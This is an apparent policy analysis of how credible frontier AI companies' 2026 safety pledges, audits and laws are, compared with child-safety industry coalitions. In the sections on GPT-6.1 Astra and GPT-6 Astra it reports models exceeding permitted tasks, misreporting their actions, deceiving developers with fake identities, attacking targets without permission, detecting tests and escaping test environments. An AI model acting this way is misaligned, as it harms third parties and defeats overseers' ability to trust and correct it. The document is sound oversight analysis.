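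The reviewers also found that nobody inside these companies clearly has the power to enforce a safety threshold by stopping a release against the leadership's wishes. OpenAI's executives can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a deployment independently of the company's leadership, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker.

The grades warrant some caution because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and not all of them graded every category. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 2.66 reflects broad agreement or a wide split. It cannot verify what companies say about themselves and assumes that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments has the same weakness. The institute also gives OpenAI inconsistent grades, a C in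 the scorecard and a C+ in the text beneath it.

The institute is not neutral either. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both for disagreeing with the institute, but two indicators cannot explain most of the gap between a C+ and an F.

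Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, made a stronger claim than the index did. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with it, he said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks leave companies room to do this under certain conditions, which is a good reason to worry but is not evidence that they plan to.

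Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is also risky. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, such as whether a developer prevents customers from removing its safeguards. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. Meta was also releasing its models openly when it published its framework in February 2025, and both companies had promised in Seoul to publish one.

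### Safety reports that came late

Companies also promised to tell the public what their tests found. But neither the reporting promise in the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul promise of openness requires companies to publish a report on the day they release a model. Three cases from 2025 show how companies used that gap.

| Model | Public release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
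| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The release was "experimental", and the report would come with general availability |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser to xAI said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not publish results at launch |

OpenAI has the best excuse, because the version of the White House commitments it signed covers only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and GPT-4.1 was probably not one. It also began posting some of the model's test results on a public page a month after its release.

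Google's excuse is weaker, because the promise covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the company's most capable model, and the public could already use it. The first report lacked detail, though Google published a longer one later that month. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The fairest verdict is that Google partly kept its promise, since it tested the model and published a report, but published it only after people had been using the model for three weeks.

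xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so only the looser Seoul promise applied to Grok 4. Employees of rival companies criticised the six-week delay, which was longer than Google's. Their employers benefited from the comparison, but the dates are public and they were right about them.

A company can also publish its report on time and still face a dispute over what its framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without precautions that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the precautions only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI may have intended that. But if a company can decide what an ambiguous rule means after being accused of breaking it, outsiders will rarely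 be able to prove a breach.

Some recent reports were published on time. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched the models the card describes. The card covers the models' biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, their ability to improve AI systems, and their use inside the company.

Companies' internal use of their models is becoming more important, because a model can do harm before launch. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. According to that disclosure, the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Several companies have since admitted that models broke out of test environments, and a safety report published on launch day comes too late to prevent such escapes.

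### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that an AI company will give something up for safety is that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

OpenAI shelved its newest model after Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions honestly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to do more than users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had made it more persistent, which helps a model work by itself for hours but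 is dangerous if the model also hides what it has done.

The decision hurt OpenAI, which had already advertised the model as state-of-the-art in coding, science and several other fields, and whose annual conference for software developers was the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to create excitement about a powerful model, but points out that investors were reacting badly to news of safety problems, which would have made a publicity stunt a strange choice.

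Other motives are easier to believe. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident, this time with a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests, would have badly damaged the company. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for the public, fear of the consequences or both, but the result for users was the same.

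It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a pledge. Its framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not deception. *Path to Astra* does discuss alignment (whether a model does what people intend) alongside the safeguards for critical cybersecurity risks, so a model that failed alignment tests might not have qualified for release under the framework. But Jain spoke of the company's own high bar. OpenAI does not seem to have published the model's scores or the pass mark, so outsiders could not have held the company to that bar if it had released the model anyway.

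The bar also did not keep every worrying model off the market. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. As Jackson recounts, the model attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

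OpenAI's decision weakens the argument that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. It paused training and withheld a finished model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This suggests that a company could promise to pause for a few weeks, with published conditions for starting again, without ruining its business. Both interruptions may have been fairly short, so they do not show that a company could survive a year-long pause.

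On the same day, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. It described the most rigorous form of these documents as a goal and was still working on a framework for them, so this was closer to a statement of intent than to a new pledge.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra under that name, but said it would build later versions on the same underlying model while working on the failings. Reports differ on whether it cancelled or delayed the model, and both descriptions are partly right. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

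Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because the next company, or OpenAI under more pressure, may decide differently. The deception section of the GPT-6.2 system card at least lets outsiders see how OpenAI approached the problem. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests would be more useful, because outsiders could then see how much the model had to improve before OpenAI would sell it.

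## Which current AI pledges are credible

The child safety coalitions' task was easier than the AI companies' in some ways and harder in others, so their record is a better guide to some AI pledges than to others.

### How far the comparison carries

CSAM is illegal almost everywhere, so a company that blocks it doesn't lose honest customers to a rival that lets it through. The tools are easy to share, since Google gives up nothing when Meta searches for the same files. A reviewer can also open a flagged file to check whether the match is correct. Even with these advantages, the coalition's members took until 2022 to start making their video fingerprints compatible.

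A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model has none of these advantages. The model may be the company's main product, and a rival may be about to sell a similar one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would switch to Anthropic. It is also much harder to tell when a company has broken its promise, because experts disagree about which test scores indicate danger and some models detect that they are being tested.

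Most of the outside pressure that improved child safety came after a scandal. If the first clear failure of a frontier safety pledge is a catastrophe, similar pressure will come too late to prevent it.

Other differences make the AI pledges easier to check. Six companies signed the White House accord, while the Tech Coalition has 60 members, so journalists and researchers have far fewer companies to watch. A developer can examine its own model closely without reading anyone's messages or being blocked by encryption. It can also lawfully invite outside researchers to test the model's hacking skills in a closed environment, whereas a researcher who collected CSAM to test a scanner would be committing a crime.

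Developers also have selfish reasons to avoid some failures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program seems to have reduced accidents but not steady pollution, perhaps because an explosion hurts the company that causes it. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers can likewise hurt its developer. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its stock market prospectus.

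AI companies should find it easier than the child safety coalitions did to keep promises about testing, documents and outside access, and harder to keep promises to stop. The record of the frontier safety frameworks fits this so far.

### Why US law leaves scanning to the companies

One difference between the two fields is legal. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so the police usually need a warrant to search someone's private files. It does not restrict private companies. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and gives what it finds to the police, courts will normally admit the evidence.

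This changes if the government makes the company search. The company may then count as the government's agent, and its search may be unlawful without a warrant. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs in some cases and allowed them to in others. It held that even the optional tests could count as government searches, because the government had done so much to encourage them. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable, given the danger of train crashes.

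A law ordering every provider to scan for CSAM could therefore backfire. Defendants would argue that each scan was an unlawful government search, and a judge who agreed could exclude the images and any evidence the police found through them. Federal law reduces this risk by requiring companies to report the abuse they find but not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court relied on that distinction when it held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as government agents.

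Even voluntary scanning has led to legal challenges. AOL's filter once matched one of four images attached to an e-mail, and an analyst at NCMEC opened the e-mail and all four images. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent, so the analyst had conducted a search. But the courts later let prosecutors use the evidence because the analyst had acted in good faith.

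In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four files because their hashes matched known abuse material, but none of its staff had opened them. An investigator then looked at them without a warrant, and the federal appeals court for the western states excluded the evidence. Appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed. The ruling matters because hash-matching generates the vast majority of reports, according to the Tech Coalition. It gives companies a reason to have somebody open every file before reporting it, which costs money and exposes staff to the images.

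The doctrine is only part of the explanation. Companies also opposed bills such as EARN IT for commercial reasons. No court has ruled on a general duty to scan, because Congress has never passed one. Britain and Australia have different constitutional rules and now require many services to look for known material.

Frontier AI has no real equivalent of this Fourth Amendment problem. A developer that tests its own model is not searching anyone's private files, so Congress could require the tests without endangering prosecutions. Companies might raise other constitutional objections, for instance that a duty to publish reports forces them to speak. But the White House accord is voluntary mainly because President Trump opposes new rules.

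### The European Union's temporary permission

In Europe the law has at times threatened to stop companies from scanning at all. In December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover web-based e-mail and messaging apps. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU because it could no longer be sure that keeping its child safety promise was legal. Reports to NCMEC concerning the EU fell by more than half within weeks.

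In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, which lets companies voluntarily scan messages for CSAM and grooming if they meet certain conditions, including publishing regular reports. In 2024 lawmakers still had not agreed on a permanent law, so they extended the exemption until 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028. Without an exemption, a company that scans private messages to keep its pledge risks breaking privacy law.

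AI companies run a similar risk if they promise to slow down together, because competition law may forbid it.

### Five questions for a current pledge

The child safety record suggests five questions to ask about any current arrangement.

1. Is it precise? Anyone could see that the Tech Coalition had missed its yearly forum, but nobody can say whether a member has enough "desire" to combat abuse.
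2. Is it costly to the company? Cheap hash-matching became common in the coalition, while classifiers, which need expensive human review, spread slowly. A cheap promise is likely to be kept but may change little.
3. Can outsiders check it? Australia's compelled notices revealed gaps in particular services that the coalition's own surveys had hidden.
4. Does a breach have consequences? The coalition has announced no sanction against a member that reported no progress.
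5. Does it cover dangers that nobody has listed yet? Hash-matching misses new abuse material, and a fixed list of dangerous capabilities could miss a new kind of AI risk in the same way.

A promise that demands more of a company is more valuable, but the company is also more tempted to break it. Good answers to the third and fourth questions therefore matter more for a demanding promise than for an easy one.

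### The White House accord

Six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. It has four layers of control, ranging from internal monitoring to board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

The signed text set no dates and named no penalty. It required companies to have processes to resolve problems promptly, and said they would meet "on a regular basis" to update their standards. The closest it came to a penalty was the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the pact as "deliberately light-touch". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

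Some dates were set on 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce its internal controls |
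| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. Several companies published their frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, so most signatories will probably announce an auditor on time. But the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could hire one on 31 December and still have no audit a year later.

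The promised steps do not look very demanding. Anthropic was working with outside evaluators before it signed. The accord may require more of Meta and of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because xAI's framework did not name a decision-maker. Nobody has said who will write the "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, a weak standard will satisfy the accord as well as a strong one.

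Outsiders will be able to see that a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because the auditor reports to the board committee and the companies did not promise to publish the results. The companies also did not define "independent", so a firm that gets most of its income from the company it audits might qualify.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but says any repercussions for missing them are unknown. But the government has leverage. According to Fortune (2026), in June it effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then let them return after working with the company on their security.

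The task force also has some powerful members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The FTC, like state attorneys general, can treat a company's broken promise as deception. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

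However, this kind of leverage is unpredictable, because the government can use it against a company that kept the accord or spare one that broke it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" on the day they signed, and when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC.

Outsiders can at least read the accord. In August the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models. The White House then declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

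The accord does fairly well on unlisted dangers, because it mentions cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats only as examples and calls for companies to monitor alignment in general. A company that took this seriously would look for bad behaviour that nobody had predicted. The companies could also add new risks at their regular meetings, although they have not said whether they will publish what they agree.

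### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is a set of ten principles, launched on 4 December 2026 when King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Buckingham Palace. Work on the principles began in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, ran confidential talks on the wording.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Some are opinions that a company cannot keep or break, such as the statement that AI is "an essential engine of human progress".

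Each principle comes with practical implications, a few of which are more definite. For example, when AI plays a part in the most important decisions about someone's health, education or legal rights, that person should be able to appeal to a human. If a hospital or court used a company's AI without offering that appeal, critics could cite the principle, but it would be hard to say whether the developer or its customer was at fault.

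It is unclear who has made the pledge. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions "participants" from these companies and Amazon but lists no signatories. It adds that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The pledge has no deadlines or penalties, and nobody has the job of checking compliance.

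The principles cover almost every danger, including "potential existential risks" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). They can be this broad only because they require so little. Their breadth would be valuable if they obliged someone to look for new dangers, but they don't.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The principles are not credible as a pledge, but they may still help a little. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, and governments could quote the companies' own words in the negotiations.

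### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and desks. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

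Anthropic's promise to METR is precise enough to check, because METR can say publicly if it loses its access. The promise also requires Anthropic to risk leaks of commercial secrets and accept conclusions it may dislike. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, less access and narrower rights to publish.

The accord deserves little credit for this arrangement, although Anthropic mentioned the accord in the announcement. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, seven weeks before Trump and the six companies signed.

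METR published its first large assessment under this access on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

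METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A company whose models speed up their own development has less time to find and fix problems.

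METR also criticised how Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's two versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

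Anthropic's sentence may well have been true, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version would have left readers too confident that the figure was below two. No survey or company statement would have exposed this, because noticing it required reading both versions. The Tech Coalition has never let an outsider examine its members' records this way.

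On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Anthropic may already have been planning the statement, so METR's assessment did not necessarily prompt it.

The redactions are a serious weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR disclosed how much was missing, so readers know that they are relying on METR's judgment.

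*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), which appeared before the embedded team had published anything, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

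The November findings partly answer this objection, since METR criticised its host in public, but the point about authority still stands. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. However, a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would bring embarrassing publicity, but a company facing a really damaging finding might accept that.

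The arrangement handles new dangers very well because evaluators who can read internal documents and talk to staff can look for dangers that nobody listed in advance. METR, for example, assessed the speed of research inside the company, which an ordinary test of a finished model would not have measured.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside a model as it works. Four organisations with different methods are more likely to notice an unexpected problem than one.

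Each assessor agrees on a scope with OpenAI, so OpenAI has a say in which questions they ask. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay may matter. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model's release, and a critical assessment that came that late would be of no use to early customers.

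By early December the arrangement was less than a month old, so it had no record to judge. A good sign would be an assessor publishing something that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, as METR did at Anthropic.

METR's presence in both companies is useful because METR can apply similar methods to each. It also means that much of what the public knows about frontier AI depends on one small nonprofit. If METR fell out with either company, few others could quickly replace it.

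### Laws that make published policies binding

A frontier safety framework begins as a voluntary document, but three laws now affect what happens when a company ignores it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

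This closes some of the gaps in the voluntary pledges. Google's three-week delay and xAI's six-week delay in 2025 broke no clear deadline, but a similar delay could now break the law. Companies that write frameworks must also describe how they use outside evaluators. If a company includes an arrangement like METR's in its framework, dropping the arrangement without first changing the framework could be a violation.

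The law sets no minimum standard for how strict a framework must be. A company that wants to weaken its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise in February 2026 would have been lawful if it met those conditions. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. This could be one reason firm promises became rarer, although the companies gave other reasons and some had softened their wording before the law existed.

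Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the main rules cover, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Midas Project alleged a violation of SB 53 in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but no fine seems to have followed by early December. The class action over the Hugging Face hack relies mainly on a computer crime law, but Duball reports that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the model acted alone.

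New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it. The federal government could also block both state laws. Members of Congress have tried to override state AI rules, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

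Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code is one way to show that they do so. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must meet the same legal duties in another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

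The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of the most powerful models. In many cases they must also use independent evaluators. They must examine four named risks, including loss of control over a model, and search for others. None of the other arrangements requires such a search as clearly.

Much of this information goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Mistral, for example, signed the code but has published no framework, so the AI Office may know more about Mistral's safety policy than the company's customers do.

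Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have fined anyone under these powers by early December, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind. Britain's online safety duties were also in force for some time before much changed.

### The antitrust suit

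On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If four bakeries agreed to bake less bread, their customers would pay more. The subscribers make a similar argument about AI models. They will have to show that there was an agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are not normally enough, since each may have reached the same view independently.

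Companies that shared hashes of CSAM had little reason to fear an antitrust suit, because nobody has a lawful interest in buying the material. A joint promise to delay a popular product is legally riskier, even if the reason is good. An advertisers' group shut down within days after X sued it, which shows that even a weak case can be effective against a small defendant. The AI companies can afford to fight, but their lawyers may still advise them to avoid firm joint commitments.

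Before the lawsuit, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The threat of litigation affects some pledges much more than others. A company can safely hire an auditor, publish a framework or admit METR's staff, because none of these steps restricts what it sells. It can also decide by itself to hold back a model, as OpenAI did. A promise to pause only if rivals pause too is riskier, especially if the companies work out the terms together, yet several developers now say this is the only kind of pause that makes sense. A law requiring all of them to wait would largely remove the legal risk, because they would be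 obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

### How the arrangements compare

The table applies the five questions to each arrangement as it stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Precise? | Costly to the company? | Can outsiders check it? | Consequences of a breach | Covers unlisted dangers? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Partly, since it gained dates | Not very | They can see who hires an auditor, but perhaps not the findings | None stated, though the government has leverage | Partly | Credible on hiring auditors, weak on acting on what they find |
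| Dumfries House Principles | No | No | No | Embarrassment | Only in general terms | Hollow |
| METR inside Anthropic | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through METR, apart from redactions | Public criticism, but Anthropic can end the access | Yes | Credible while the access lasts |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Depends on the agreed scopes | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions and delays | Public criticism | Probably | Promising but untested |
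| Frameworks under SB 53 | Yes on publication, no on strictness | Moderately | Yes, for published documents | Up to $1 million per violation | Only catastrophic risks | Credible on publication, weak on content |
| Frameworks under the RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Moderately | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Similar to SB 53 | Not yet in force |
| EU code | Mostly | Moderately | Mainly the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | Yes | The most credible, if the Commission enforces the law |

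The verdict on the accord could change soon. If the companies name their auditors by 31 December and let them publish their findings, the accord would come close to Anthropic's arrangement with METR and would bring similar scrutiny to companies that have so far allowed outsiders much less access. If they only name the auditors, the public will know that the companies are being audited but not what the auditors have found.
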